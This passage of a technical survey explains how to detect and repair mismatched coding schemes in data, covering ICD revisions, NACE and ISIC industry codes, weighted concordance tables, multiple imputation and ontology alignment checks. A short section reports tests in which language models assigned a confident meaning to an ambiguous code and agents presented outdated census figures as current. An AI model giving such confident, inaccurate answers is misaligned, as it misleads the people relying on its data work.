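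A single typing error can do similar damage. A code that doesn't exist in the right scheme has a probability of zero there, which rules the scheme out however well it fits the other records. Ceritli, Williams and Geddes (2019), in *ptype*, solved this for an easier problem, which is to work out whether a column contains integers, dates or some other type of data. Their model allows each row to be a normal value, a missing value or an anomaly:

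P(row | type) = π₁ · P(row | normal) + π₂ · P(row | missing) + π₃ · P(row | anomaly)

The three weights add up to 1, with the largest on normal values. An error then lowers the probability of the right type without reducing it to zero. The same change would work for classification schemes. Like the simpler formula, the model treats rows as independent. If one patient has thirty visits for the same illness, counting them as thirty separate pieces of evidence would greatly overstate the certainty of the result.

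Software that detects coding schemes doesn't always report its confidence. The R function *guess_version* guesses whether a set of codes belongs to ICD-9 or ICD-10. According to its documentation, the function can guess wrong, and it labels ambiguous codes "with no indication of uncertainty". A later step in a pipeline couldn't distinguish such a guess from a scheme that the hospital had declared.

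### Looking for sudden changes in frequency

Someone who has years of data can look for a change of scheme without listing the schemes that might have been used. When coders switch, the counts of some categories jump, as they did in American insurance claims in October 2015. The test relies on the things being counted changing more slowly than the codes. Bustos and colleagues make the same assumption to link versions of the trade classification. They reason that if imports of a product usually look similar from one year to the next, they should also look similar across a revision. A recession or an epidemic can also make counts jump, so a good test includes an estimate of what the count would have been without a new scheme.

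A study of the US Veterans Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the armed forces, did this on a large scale. Nelson, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *An AI Method for Assessing Coding Consistency in a Large Dataset*, examined the move from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM in these steps:

1. Put old and new codes into one cluster if the government's equivalence tables link them, directly or through other codes. Of the 6,707 clusters, 700 were common enough to study, and 687 of those had usable data.
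2. Train a separate deep-learning model for each cluster on weekly records from 2001 to September 2015. The model predicts the next week's visits from the previous 12 weeks and 860 covariates, such as the numbers of patients, laboratory tests and prescriptions.
3. After the switch, calculate A = |actual visits − predicted visits| ÷ the standard deviation of the model's errors before the switch.
4. Flag the cluster if A is greater than 4.

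The covariates help separate a change in health from a change in coding, since a real rise in diabetes should also raise prescriptions for diabetes drugs.

In the first week after the switch, the method flagged 323 of the 687 clusters (47%). The model's scores agreed well with human judgements of 98 clusters (AUROC 0.936). Over the following year, the median of A was 3.94, just below the threshold, so no more than half of the clusters can have passed it. This conflicts with the preprint's statement that more than half shifted dramatically in that year.

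The published version of the study, *Are ICD codes reliable for observational studies?* by Nelson, Yin and colleagues (2024), reports that reviewers found problematic changes in 66% of a random sample of clusters, and that 37% had no apparent explanation. The wording leaves unclear whether the 37% is a share of the changes or of all the sampled clusters. George Washington University's press statement, *Are ICD Codes Reliable for Observational Studies?* (2024), treats it as a share of the changes. If that is correct, about a quarter of the sampled clusters changed for no apparent reason; otherwise, more than a third did.

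Two features of the method could inflate the number of alarms. The researchers took the standard deviation from the same weeks they had used to train the models, and models usually fit their training data better than new data. Some ordinary forecasting errors may therefore have exceeded the threshold. The clusters also depend on the equivalence tables, so an incorrect link in a table would look like a change in coding.

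The variation between sites is harder to attribute to the tables. Nelson and colleagues compared each site's rates after the switch with its own earlier rates and found that the same cluster changed very differently from site to site. Lasting differences in local health would not produce this pattern. A bad link would tend to shift rates in the same direction at most sites, because all their data went through the same tables. Differences in how each site applied the new codes seem more likely, though the study doesn't establish them as the cause.

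Comparing sites can also reveal a difference in coding when there has been no switch. English hospital records use two separate fields to describe how a baby was delivered, and *Evaluating maternity care using national administrative health datasets* checked whether the two agreed at 136 hospital trusts. They agreed for 96.3% of births overall, but for less than 92% at 11 trusts. Those 11 trusts handled 7% of the births but accounted for 99% of the cases in which the fields disagreed about breech and vacuum deliveries. Random typing errors would have been spread much more evenly across the trusts.

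An abrupt change in a code's frequency isn't enough to identify the cause. Virnig's *Managing the Transition from ICD-9 to ICD-10*, a presentation for users of Medicare data, reports that 4.3% of hip fractures had a code for how the injury happened under ICD-9 but only 0.05% did under ICD-10. The new scheme has many more codes of this kind, but coders weren't using them. When the frequency of one condition changes abruptly, Virnig suggests comparing it with neighbouring conditions, as with angina and heart attacks. If one falls while the other rises by a similar number, patients have probably moved between the two categories.

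The test misses coding changes that don't alter the totals. *Implementation of ICD-10 in Canada* found little change, when the country adopted ICD-10, in the frequency of a standard set of serious conditions that researchers use to adjust for patients' health. Someone watching only those conditions would not have noticed the new scheme. The test would also find nothing in a file that has used a foreign scheme from the start. An agent that receives one file, with no earlier data or other sites to compare it with, can't run the test.

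### Coding the same records twice

Frequency tests compare different people or different periods. Dual coding, also called bridge coding, avoids this by applying both schemes to the same records. American statisticians have done this for causes of death since at least the fifth revision of the ICD. For each cause *i*, they calculate a comparability ratio:

Cᵢ = deaths from cause *i* under the new scheme ÷ deaths from cause *i* under the old scheme

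Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, report the results for the tenth revision, which the United States adopted for deaths in 1999. Staff at the National Center for Health Statistics took 1,852,671 death certificates from 1996, about 80% of that year's total, and coded them again under ICD-10. Blood poisoning (septicemia) was the underlying cause of 17,791 of these deaths under ICD-9 and 21,258 under ICD-10, so its ratio is 21,258 ÷ 17,791, or 1.19. Some ratios were further from 1:

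| Cause of death | Ratio | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.55 | ICD-10 includes "Alzheimer's-type dementia", which ICD-9 counted as presenile dementia |
| Septicemia | 1.19 | Coders now choose it over pneumonia when a certificate lists both |
| Cancer | 1.01 | Gains from pneumonia and losses to other categories nearly cancel out |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.70 | Coders more often treat pneumonia as the result of another illness |

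The fall in pneumonia deaths would be hard to find by comparing the two lists of diseases. A certificate often names several conditions, and coders follow a rule to decide which of them started the chain of events leading to death. ICD-10 widened the range of illnesses that can explain pneumonia, so coders are now more likely to attribute the death of someone with heart disease and pneumonia to heart disease. Dual coding captures the effect of such rules because it runs the whole process twice. It also captures mistakes, such as the errors in the coding software that caused part of the fall in deaths from viral hepatitis, which had a ratio of 0.83.

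Analysts use the ratios to adjust older figures. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratios for 113 Selected Causes of Death* gives the example of 317 septicemia deaths in 1998. Multiplying that count by the ratio of 1.19 gives about 377, so a count of 377 in 1999 would mean no real increase.

A category can change even if its ratio is near 1. If 200 of 1,000 deaths leave a category and 200 others enter it, the ratio is exactly 1, but a fifth of the original deaths are now coded elsewhere. Comparing the two codes for each person reveals this. *The impact on relative risk estimates of inconsistencies between ICD-9 and ICD-10* did so for about 2.3 million deaths and found that the share that stayed in the matching category ranged from 26% to 100%, depending on the cause. Statisticians also need a table of these paired codes to estimate the weights in a concordance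 table.

The ratios of ICD-10 to ICD-9 counts also go out of date. Doctors wrote "Alzheimer's-type dementia" on more death certificates each year, which increased the number of deaths that ICD-10 would move into the Alzheimer's category. In 1998, 22,725 deaths were coded under ICD-9 as Alzheimer's disease and 15,672 as presenile dementia. Anderson and colleagues add the two to approximate the ICD-10 count, which gives a ratio of at least 1.69 instead of 1.55. The CDC, the US public health agency, also cautions against applying the national ratios to individual age groups, races or sexes, because the mix of causes within a category may differ between them.

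Dual coding takes a lot of work, even for a national office. More than 450,000 of the certificates couldn't be processed by the software, and staff had coded only 13,703 of those by hand in time for the report. The method also requires the original text and a known pair of schemes, so it measures a mismatch that someone already suspects. If a file includes descriptions as well as codes, its recipient can look for signs of a mismatch on a smaller scale by recoding a few hundred records under the expected scheme and checking whether the disagreements cluster in particular categories.

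### Asking a language model

A pipeline could also ask a language model which scheme a file uses, or whether it is possible to tell. If the only information is the code 38.21, the correct answer is that the scheme can't be identified. Even a stronger model would need a date, a publisher or more records to identify it.

Related tests suggest that models often answer even when they may not know the coding scheme. All three models that Zhao and colleagues asked about the code 3821 gave it a meaning, and most of the agents in Mazumder and Lia's test presented an old census figure as current. Neither team asked the models directly whether they knew the scheme, so the results don't show how often a model would admit doubt if prompted to.

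*The Code Says 999999*, a guide to processing survey data with language models, warns that a model asked to combine datasets will propose a match for every field without indicating which matches lose information or are impossible. For example, if one survey records income in dollars and another in broad bands, a model might convert each band to its midpoint without mentioning the loss. The guide offers no measurements, and its claim is too sweeping, because Claude Haiku 4.5 did object, though wrongly, to the redefined NAND gate in the study by Thota and colleagues.

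False alarms matter because most files are probably in the expected scheme. Suppose 20 of 1,000 files use a different scheme, and a model flags 90% of those but also 10% of the others. It would raise 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only about one alarm in six would be real. A test of how well a model flags files therefore has to include files whose scheme is clear as well as files whose scheme is unknown.

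The guide recommends giving the same task to two models and sending disagreements to a person. This would have exposed the guesses about 3821, but it works less well when both models have learned the same familiar meaning. If each model is wrong about 20% of codes and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only 4% of them, but if they learned from the same texts, both could be wrong about as many as 20%. For example, two models that know the older revision better might well agree that 38.21 means waste treatment in a file that uses NACE Rev. 2.1.

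An ordinary program can do part of this work more reliably than the model. It can look up each code in every candidate scheme and issue a warning when more than one meaning is possible, as medicalcoder does for "7993". The model then receives all the meanings, so detecting the ambiguity doesn't depend on its recall.

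## Repair by concordance table: splitting and merging categories with weights

Once the recipient of a file knows its source scheme, they can use a concordance table to translate it into the target scheme. Eurostat's *Correspondence table* (2021) describes such a table as showing where, and to what extent, the categories of one classification appear in another. Many tables omit the extent and list only which codes are linked, which is enough to rename or merge categories but not to split one.

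### Renaming, merging and splitting

The effect on the data depends on the kind of link. Most of the examples below are American disease codes from HHS's *General Equivalence Mappings Documentation for Technical Users*, the National Center for Health Statistics' *Diagnosis Code Set General Equivalence Mappings* (2018) and Virnig's presentation.

| Link | Example | Effect on the counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
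| One-to-one | Obstruction of the bile duct is 576.2 in ICD-9-CM and K83.1 in ICD-10-CM | The code changes but the count doesn't |
| Many-to-one | ICD-9-CM has seven codes for a primary tuberculous infection, depending on how the doctor confirmed it, and ICD-10-CM has one | The old counts add up to the new one |
| One-to-many | ICD-9-CM has one code for carcinoma in situ of the breast, and ICD-10-CM has 12, depending on the type and the side | Someone must divide the old count |
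| Many-to-many | ISIC Rev. 3 spread class 3909 over eight classes, some of which also took goods from other classes | Someone must divide the old counts and then add up the parts |

Merging loses detail but introduces no error, because every record in the old categories belongs in the merged category. Splitting requires detail that the old data doesn't contain. For example, a count of breast carcinomas under ICD-9-CM doesn't include how many were on the left side. Huang therefore calls the translated figures imputations, meaning estimates of what an office would have recorded if it had used the target scheme.

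### The arithmetic of a weighted table

The move of property developers out of "Construction" in NACE makes a simple example. Suppose a region has 100 firms under construction in Rev. 2 (S1) and 40 under real estate (S2). In Rev. 2.1, the developers move from construction (T1) to real estate (T2). If 30% of the firms in S1 are developers and nothing else changes, the concordance table has these weights:

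| Source category | Firms | Weight to T1 | Weight to T2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S1, construction in Rev. 2 | 100 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| S2, real estate in Rev. 2 | 40 | 0 | 1 |

Huang's Crossmaps framework describes such a table as a set of source keys (S1 and S2), a set of target keys (T1 and T2), the links between them, and a weight for each link. If *xᵢ* is the figure for source category *i*, and *wᵢₖ* is the share of it that goes to target category *k*, the figure for the target category is:

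yₖ = Σ xᵢ · wᵢₖ, summed over all source categories i linked to k

T1 therefore gets 100 × 0.7 = 70 firms, and T2 gets 100 × 0.3 + 40 × 1 = 70.

Huang sets two conditions that a program can check before it changes any data:

- **Coverage:** the table has a link for every source category that appears in the data.
- **Preserved totals:** the weights leaving each source category add up to 1.

The second condition keeps the overall total the same, because Σ yₖ = Σ xᵢ · (wᵢ₁ + wᵢ₂ + …) = Σ xᵢ. In this example, the total is 140 before and after.

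The table needs to cover every source code because software usually joins the data to the table on that code. An ordinary join drops any row without a match and gives no error message. If S2 were missing from the table, the result would be 70 firms in T1 and 30 in T2, and 40 firms would be lost.

Checking that the weights for each source category add up to 1 can catch errors that comparing overall totals misses. Suppose someone mistyped the weights for S1 as 0.8 and 0.3 and the weight for S2 as 0.75. S1 would then produce 110 firms instead of 100, and S2 would produce 30 instead of 40, so the total would still be 140. But the weights would add up to 1.1 for S1 and 0.75 for S2, showing that both categories have errors.

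Neither condition tests whether the weights are right. If someone swapped the two weights for S1, the table would still meet both conditions and would put 30 firms in T1 and 110 in T2. A table for the wrong source scheme can also pass if it contains every code in the file, because homonyms such as ISIC's 3699 satisfy the coverage condition.

If the figure for S2 is missing, T2 is 30 plus an unknown number. Some programs return "missing" for T2, which discards the 30 known firms, while others treat the gap as zero and return 30. Huang recommends deciding how to treat missing figures before applying the table, since either choice is an assumption about the data.

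The table works in only one direction. Read backwards, the weights leaving T1 add up to 0.7 and those leaving T2 add up to 1.3. An analyst who wants to go back has to calculate new weights from the numbers of firms:

vₖᵢ = xᵢ · wᵢₖ ÷ yₖ

All of T1 goes to S1, while 30/70 of T2 goes to S1 and 40/70 to S2. These shares depend on how many firms each source category had. In a region with 400 firms in S2, only 30 of the 430 firms in T2 would go back to S1, although the original table would still be correct.

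### What the weights can't do for a single firm

The weights show how many S1 firms belong in T2 but not which ones. Someone who needs a code for each firm, as the inspectorate in the earlier example would, has to choose a rule. The table compares two such rules with applying the weights to the totals:

| Method | Firms in T1 | Firms in T2 | Firms with the wrong code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apply the weights to the totals | 70 | 70 | No firm gets a code |
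| Put every S1 firm in T1, its likeliest target | 100 | 40 | 30 |
| Put 70 of the S1 firms in T1 and 30 in T2, chosen at random | 70 | 70 | 42 on average |

Assigning each firm to its most likely target gives the fewest wrong codes, but the totals are wrong. The random choice corrects the totals but miscodes more firms, because on average 21 of the 30 firms it moves to T2 are builders, and 21 developers stay in T1. Getting both the codes and the totals right would require more information about each firm, such as a description of its business.

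Translating the firms to the new scheme and back shows how much information the codes have lost. Suppose a program gives each firm a target code at random, using the weights, and then a source code at random, using the reverse weights. The chance that an S1 firm gets its original code back is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 30/70, or about 83%. For an S2 firm, the chance is 40/70, or about 57%. The totals still return to 100 and 40 on average, because about 17 firms wrongly move in each direction, so an analyst who compared only the totals would miss the loss.

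Using several tables in a row causes similar errors. Chasiotis, Stavropoulos and colleagues describe a Eurostat R package in *Creating Correspondence Tables Between Two Statistical Classifications* that can build a candidate table between two schemes by going through intermediate ones. Huang shows that tables with weights can be combined into one by multiplying them as matrices. The multiplication assumes that the firms in an intermediate category divide in the same way wherever they came from. If a third scheme separated developers from other real estate firms again, the combined table would send 30/70 of the S2 firms to the new developers' category, although none of them is a developer.

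Weights can also hide differences between the parts of a category. Suppose the 100 firms in S1 have 2,200 workers and 66 accidents a year, which is 30 accidents per 1,000 workers. Splitting both figures between builders and developers with the same weights gives each group a rate of 30, even if nearly all the accidents happen on building sites.

Merging the categories avoids these problems. The total for T1 and T2 is exactly 140, whatever the weights. Huang found a similar case in industrial statistics from the United Nations Industrial Development Organization. In 1990, Romania reported a single figure for two ISIC classes, 1531 and 1532. A script by Ardelean and colleagues, who were studying trade and economic growth, gave half of the figure to each class and then added up the classes in each three-digit group. Since both classes belong to group 153, the arbitrary split had no effect on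 the group's total.

The script didn't list its weights, and reading the code alone wouldn't show which countries and years it had changed. Huang recovered the weights by replacing every reported figure with 1,000 and running the splitting step. An output of 500 meant a weight of 0.5. The method is harder to use on scripts with many nested conditions.

### Where the weights come from

The most direct source of weights is dual coding, in which the same records are coded under both schemes. *A New Approach to Industry and Occupation Recoding in the CPS* (Pollard, 2019) describes how the US Census Bureau did this when it replaced its 1990 industry and occupation codes. Staff recoded the jobs of 146,686 people from the 1990 census under the 2000 scheme, using the descriptions that people had given. They then reviewed suspicious pairs of codes and corrected or removed more than 5,300 records,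 some because the description was too vague to code consistently. The published tables give the percentage of workers in each old category who belong in each new one.

For example, 73.1% of the workers in "gas and steam supply systems" (code 451 in 1990) went to natural gas distribution and 24.4% to pipeline transportation. The rest went to two other kinds of utility. These percentages match a sample of only 197 workers, 48 of them in pipeline transportation. If the Bureau drew the sample at random, the true share for pipeline transportation could easily be anywhere from about 18% to 30%.

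Pollard used these tables to build a consistent series of industries and occupations from 1976 to 2019 for the Current Population Survey, the monthly American survey of employment. To give each worker a code in a broad category, Pollard assigned each old code to the category with the largest share of its workers. About 76% of the workers under code 451 belong in utilities, so the table puts all of them there, including the 24% who work in pipelines and belong in transport. The survey switched to newer codes in 2003 and began to count pipeline workers under transport, so part of any change in the two industries that year would come from the table, although pipelines are a small part of both industries.

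When no office has coded the same records under both classifications, analysts may base the weights on shares of employment, production or trade, or divide a category equally. They also have to consider what unit the weights are based on. In the example, 30% of the *firms* in S1 are developers. If the builders have 2,100 workers and the developers 100, developers account for less than 5% of the *workers*. Applying the weight of 0.3 to all 2,200 workers would assign 660 to the developers instead of 100.

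A table can also be right for one population and wrong for another. In a region where 60 of the 100 firms in S1 are developers, the true totals are 40 and 100, but the table still gives 70 and 70. Coverage is complete and the weights still sum to 1, so the error would pass both of Huang's checks. For the same reason, the CDC warns against applying national comparability ratios to particular groups.

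The population can also change over time. The Census Bureau's sample describes people working around 1990, but the Current Population Survey kept using the 1990 codes until 2002. A table based on that sample may not suit workers at the end of the period, especially in fields such as computing. Pollard's method is less sensitive to this change than weights would be, because its result changes only when a different category becomes the largest.

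### Giving each record several possible codes

A single set of weights doesn't show how uncertain the translation is. The Census Bureau tackled this problem in the 1980s, when researchers wanted to compare jobs in the 1970 and 1980 censuses. The Bureau had heavily revised its occupation codes between the two, and recoding millions of old records by hand would have cost too much. A team that included the statisticians Clifford Clogg and Donald Rubin used multiple imputation instead, which gives each record several plausible codes. Weidman (1989), in *Industry and Occupation Imputation*, sets out the method:

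1. Take 127,125 records from the 1970 census that staff have coded under both schemes.
2. For each 1970 code that leads to several 1980 codes, fit models that estimate the probability of each one from a person's characteristics, such as sex, race, age, education and hours worked.
3. Draw five plausible sets of coefficients for each model, to reflect the uncertainty of the estimates.
4. With each set, calculate the probabilities for every person in the larger census files and draw one 1980 code at random. Each person then has five codes, which may or may not agree.

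The team did this for about 1.7 million records. The 1970 industry code for libraries (859) shows how the models worked. Among the records with both codes, 189 people moved to the 1980 code 852, eight to 850, three to 841 and two to 842. An ordinary concordance table would give these codes weights of 0.936, 0.040, 0.015 and 0.010 for everyone. The team instead fitted three models in a row. One separated code 852 from the rest, another separated 850 from the remaining two, and the last separated 841 from 842. Each used a logistic regression:

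P(more common code) = exp(x · β) ÷ (1 + exp(x · β))

Here x describes the person and β holds the coefficients, so the weights can differ between, say, a young graduate and an older worker without a degree. This partly addresses the problem of applying one average to different groups.

The last of the three models was fitted to data on only five people, but the characteristics could combine in 2,304 ways. Clogg, Rubin and colleagues explain in *Multiple Imputation of Industry and Occupation Codes in Census Public-Use Samples* (1991) that many of the regressions had too little data for the usual method of estimation, so they added a small amount of artificial data to every combination. This pulls the estimates towards the average share for the code, so a model with very few real records gives results close to an ordinary weight.

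To use the result, an analyst repeats the calculation with each of the five sets of codes, averages the answers and looks at how much they differ. Rubin's formula for the variance of the average is:

T = W + (1 + 1/m) · B

W is the ordinary sampling variance, averaged over the sets, B is the variance between the answers, and m is the number of sets. Suppose five sets of codes put 65, 76, 69, 72 and 68 of the S1 firms in T1. The average is 70 and B is 17.5. If the file covers every firm in the region, W is zero, so T is (1 + 1/5) × 17.5 = 21 and the standard error is about 4.6 firms. The fixed weight of 0.7 also gives 70, but doesn't show that the true number might be 65 or 75.

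An analyst can't tell from the five codes which one is right for a particular person. The codes also leave out some of the uncertainty, because the team ignored most pairs of codes that occurred only once among the records with both codes, since they might be clerical errors. This left 34 of the 1970 industries with a single 1980 code, which everyone in those industries received in all five sets. If a few of these people belonged elsewhere, the five sets would not reflect that uncertainty.

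Weidman also warns that the imputed codes can't reflect characteristics the models omit. For instance, the industry models left out earnings. If two parts of an old industry pay very differently, a study using the imputed industry codes would tend to understate the gap.

*Analyses of Public Use Decennial Census Data* (Schenker, Treiman and Weidman, 1993) compares using imputed codes with analysing only the 127,125 records that have both codes. The imputed files have about 13 times as many records, so their ordinary sampling error is less than a third as large, but imputation adds its own error. The imputed files are therefore most useful for small groups, where the smaller file may contain only a handful of people, and for categories that mostly map to a single new code.

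### Equivalence tables without weights

The official equivalence tables for American disease codes, called the General Equivalence Mappings (GEMs), have no weights. The National Center for Health Statistics writes in its guide that "GEMs are not crosswalks". The GEMs list acceptable translations, and users must choose among them according to their purpose.

For example, the ICD-9-CM code 599.72, for microscopic hematuria (traces of blood in the urine), has three possible translations: benign essential, asymptomatic and other microscopic hematuria. The old code doesn't contain the information needed to choose between them. Someone with the patient's medical record can look it up, but someone with only the codes needs a general rule, such as always choosing the closest description or the most common code. The guide advises users to document their rule, because two hospitals with different rules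 would produce different data from the same GEMs.

The GEMs consist of two files, one for each direction, and neither is simply the reverse of the other. The file from ICD-10-CM to ICD-9-CM maps a laceration of the right renal artery (S35.411A) to an injury to the renal artery (902.41). The other file maps 902.41 only to an unspecified injury of an unspecified renal artery (S35.403A). HHS explains that the tables avoid adding detail that the original code lacks, unless no better translation exists. A record of this laceration therefore loses both the type of injury and the side when it is converted to ICD-9-CM and back, even though each step follows the official table.

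Each entry has flags that describe the translation. The "approximate" flag is off only if the two codes have equivalent meanings and translate solely to each other in both files. It can be on even when the names are identical. Both schemes have a category called "Other specified bacterial diseases", but the one in ICD-10-CM includes rhinoscleroma, a rare infection of the nose that has its own code in ICD-9-CM. A program that matched the names would not detect any difference unless it also checked the flag.

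The other flags mark cases that don't fit simple weighting. Codes for patients who took too little of a prescribed drug have no counterpart in ICD-9-CM, so their entries carry a "no map" flag. The "combination" flag marks a code whose meaning can only be expressed by several codes together. Severe sepsis with septic shock, for instance, is one code in ICD-10-CM but two in ICD-9-CM, so a patient with it should count once under each of the two older codes. Weights of 0.5 would halve both counts, and weights of 1 would break Huang's rule that the weights add up to 1. The rule suits workers or turnover, which an analyst divides between categories, but not diagnoses when one patient can have several.

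Payment systems often need each code to convert to exactly one other code. *ICD-10-CM/PCS to ICD-9-CM Reimbursement Mappings* (2015), from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, provides a separate one-to-one table for this purpose. If a researcher used that table to count diseases, choices made for paying hospitals would affect the counts.

### Software that chooses a match by default

Some software makes the choice by default. The R package *concordance*, by Liao, Kim and colleagues, who describe it in *Product Concordance*, links several schemes for traded goods and industries. According to R Documentation's *Concording Different Classification Codes*, the package by default returns the match with the largest share, and returns the first match only when several tie for the largest. Huang's statement that it returns the first match by default is therefore correct only for ties.

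Two matches can, however, tie for the highest weight. Liao and colleagues give the example of code 854690 in the Harmonized System, for electrical insulators made of materials other than glass or ceramics. It matches two American industry codes, 326199 and 335932, with a weight of 0.5 each. By default, the package returns only the code that comes first, 326199, "All Other Plastics Product Manufacturing". An analyst who used this result would assign all trade in these insulators to makers of plastic products.

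Users can ask for all the matches and their weights, which are shares of the number of matching codes, not of trade or employment. The broader product code 8546, for electrical insulators of any material, matches five six-digit industry codes, so each gets 0.2. At the four-digit level, group 3271 gets 0.4 because it contains two of the five, 327110 and 327113, and it would get the same weight even if it produced hardly any insulators.

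Codes 327113 and 327110 come from different editions of the North American scheme. Code 327113 covered porcelain electrical supplies until the 2012 edition merged it into 327110. The package combines several editions, so it counts much the same industry twice, which doubles its weight. The weights still add up to 1, and nothing in the output would alert the user to the error.

### Choices that nobody else can see

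Humlum's table for Danish occupations shows how much judgement can go into a translation. Ma, Huang and Haensch (2025), who tested language models on Danish occupations in *Can Large Language Models Advance Crosswalks*, report that Statistics Denmark publishes a partial table for the detailed versions of the two schemes. It links 332 pairs of codes, but the older list has 570 codes and the newer one 559. At least 238 of the old codes therefore have no official link, and researchers have to decide for themselves where workers with those codes belong.

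Humlum filled such gaps using changes in workers' recorded codes. This resembles dual coding, because the same person has a code under each scheme. But the codes describe different dates, and someone whose code changed may have changed jobs. An analyst has to decide how common a change must be before it counts as a link between the schemes, and a different threshold could produce a different table. Readers of Humlum's paper have to find the separate notes to see such choices.

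Researchers can translate occupations differently even when they start from the same official tables. IPUMS, a data centre at the University of Minnesota, uses Census Bureau tables to translate occupations into consistent detailed codes. Pollard used the same kind of tables to build consistent broad categories, and notes that the different goals can lead to different assignments. *Harmonizing the 2010 and 2002 Census Occupation Coding Schemes* (2019), a paper on the IPUMS method, argues that a shared translation is better than having each researcher make their own, partly because their results may differ.

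Huang proposes publishing the weights so that other people can check them and try alternatives. In the example, if the share of S1 firms that belong in T1 could reasonably be anything from 0.5 to 0.9, T1 has between 50 and 90 firms. A conclusion that holds across that range doesn't depend on the exact weight. Someone who receives only the total of 70 can't check whether it holds.

A shared translation can also change after people have used it. In 2025, IPUMS revised its harmonised occupation variable, OCC2010, reclassifying registered nurses, among other occupations. Curran asked on the IPUMS forum, in *OCC2010 Revision History (crosswalk request)*, how to reproduce the earlier version. The reply included two tables for doing so, and a recommendation to check first how the changes affected the results. Two studies that report using OCC2010 may therefore classify nurses differently, depending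 on when their authors downloaded the data.

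## Repair by ontology matching: testing links with logic

A concordance table can pass every arithmetic check and still link the wrong categories. In ontology matching, a field of computer science, software checks a set of links by working out what they imply and looking for contradictions. This method requires both schemes to be written as ontologies, which are formal descriptions of categories and their relations. For example, from the statements "every landfill is a waste plant" and "no waste plant is a farm", software can conclude that no landfill is a farm.

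An alignment is a set of proposed links between the categories of two ontologies. Dilworth, Cotovio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interoperability among Defence and National Security Ontologies*, write each link as a group of four items:

⟨e₁, e₂, r, c⟩

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two categories, r is the relation between them (the same, narrower or broader), and c is a confidence, usually between 0 and 1. For example, a program might propose with a confidence of 0.9 that NACE's 38.31, the dismantling of wrecks, is narrower than ISIC's 3830, materials recovery. This number only expresses how well the link fits the program's evidence, whereas a weight would give the share of 38.31 that belongs in 3830.

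### How a matcher proposes links

A matcher is a program that produces an alignment by collecting candidate links and selecting the best ones. Some matchers also repair the result. *LogMap* (Jiménez-Ruiz and Cuenca Grau, 2011) describes a matcher of the same name that researchers still use. LogMap splits each category's name into words, adds synonyms and variants if the user supplies a dictionary, and links categories whose words match. It then compares the two categories' neighbours in their hierarchies and gives the link low confidence if the neighbours don't match. For instance, two medical ontologies both have a category called "trapezoid", but one places it among polygons and the other among bones. LogMap also looks for further links near those it has accepted, because the neighbours of a correctly matched pair often match too. *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment*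 (Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version in which a language model checks the links that LogMap can't confidently accept or reject.

The matcher that Rovai (2026) presents in *Open Ontologies* combines six kinds of similarity, each between 0 and 1:

score = 0.25 · name + 0.20 · properties + 0.15 · parents + 0.15 · instances + 0.15 · restrictions + 0.10 · neighbours

Instances are the individual things recorded under a category, and restrictions are logical conditions on its members. The matcher then keeps only the best partner for each category and drops links below a threshold. In a test on mouse and human anatomy, 96% of the selected links were correct, compared with 71% without the one-to-one rule. Changing the weights made almost no difference, because most categories had only a name to compare. The one-to-one rule is less suitable when one scheme splits a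 category that the other keeps whole. For example, it could link ISIC's 3830 to either 38.31 or 38.32 in NACE Rev. 2, but not both.

In the anatomy test, links with higher confidence scores were more often correct. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 increased the share of proposed links that were correct from 64% to 98%, but reduced the share of true links the matcher found from 81% to 69%. However, the score measures resemblance, so unrelated categories with the same name can also score highly. When the matcher can compare only names, it multiplies their similarity by 0.85, which gives two categories with identical names a score of 0.85 even if their meanings are unrelated. That is above the threshold of 0.80, which gave the best balance in this test between avoiding wrong links and finding true ones.

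Links can also cause errors when combined. *Detecting and Correcting Conservativity Principle Violations in Ontology-to-Ontology Mappings* (Solimando, Jiménez-Ruiz and Guerrini, 2014) gives an example from the oil industry. A matcher proposed that an exploration wellbore in one ontology is the same as an exploration borehole in the other (confidence 0.8). It also proposed that every exploration wellbore is an exploration well (0.6). Together, these links imply that every exploration borehole is a well, although the second ontology treats boreholes and wells as separate categories. A user who searches the merged system for wells then also gets wellbores. Neither confidence score reflects this error, because the matcher scores each link separately.

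### Coherence and conservativity

An alignment is coherent if merging the two ontologies through it doesn't make any category logically impossible. Suppose that someone writes both revisions of NACE as ontologies and links them by name:

1. In Rev. 2, every property developer is a construction firm.
2. In Rev. 2.1, every property developer is a real estate firm, and no real estate firm is a construction firm.
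3. The alignment equates "property developer" in the two revisions, and likewise "construction firm".

A property developer would now have to be a construction firm and not be one, so nothing can belong to that category. In symbols, let A ⊑ B mean that every A is a B, let ⊥ be the empty category, and let ⊨ mean "implies". Solimando and colleagues call an alignment M between the ontologies O₁ and O₂ incoherent if, for some category A:

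O₁ ∪ O₂ ∪ M ⊨ A ⊑ ⊥, but O₁ ∪ O₂ ⊭ A ⊑ ⊥

An incoherent merge can still be consistent, which means that some possible state of the world satisfies all its statements. In the example, a world with no property developers satisfies them. The contradiction appears only when someone adds a developer to the data, so a merge checked only for consistency can pass before the data arrive and fail afterwards.

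An alignment is conservative if it forces no new subclass relations among one ontology's own categories. The difference in detail between ISIC and NACE supplies an example:

1. NACE Rev. 2 has two separate categories, the dismantling of wrecks (38.31) and the recovery of sorted materials (38.32).
2. ISIC Rev. 4 has a single category, materials recovery (3830).
3. The alignment equates 3830 with 38.31, and also with 38.32.

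It follows that every firm that dismantles wrecks also recovers sorted materials, and vice versa. If the ontologies do not state that the two NACE categories exclude each other, no category becomes impossible. But the merge has changed the meaning of NACE's categories, although the alignment was only supposed to connect them to ISIC's. Making each NACE category narrower than 3830, instead of equal to it, removes the problem.

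Researchers usually test for an approximate version of conservativity. As *A semantic approach to mapping the Provenance Ontology to Basic Formal Ontology* (2024) explains, no algorithm can decide in general whether a merge leaves everything that follows from an ontology unchanged. Software therefore compares only the subclass relations between named categories before and after the merge. Any new relation is a real change, but the comparison can miss other changes.

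### Removing or weakening links

To repair an incoherent alignment, a program looks for the fewest links whose removal makes every category possible again. It can treat each equivalence as two one-way links and remove only one of them, which weakens the equivalence to a subclass relation.

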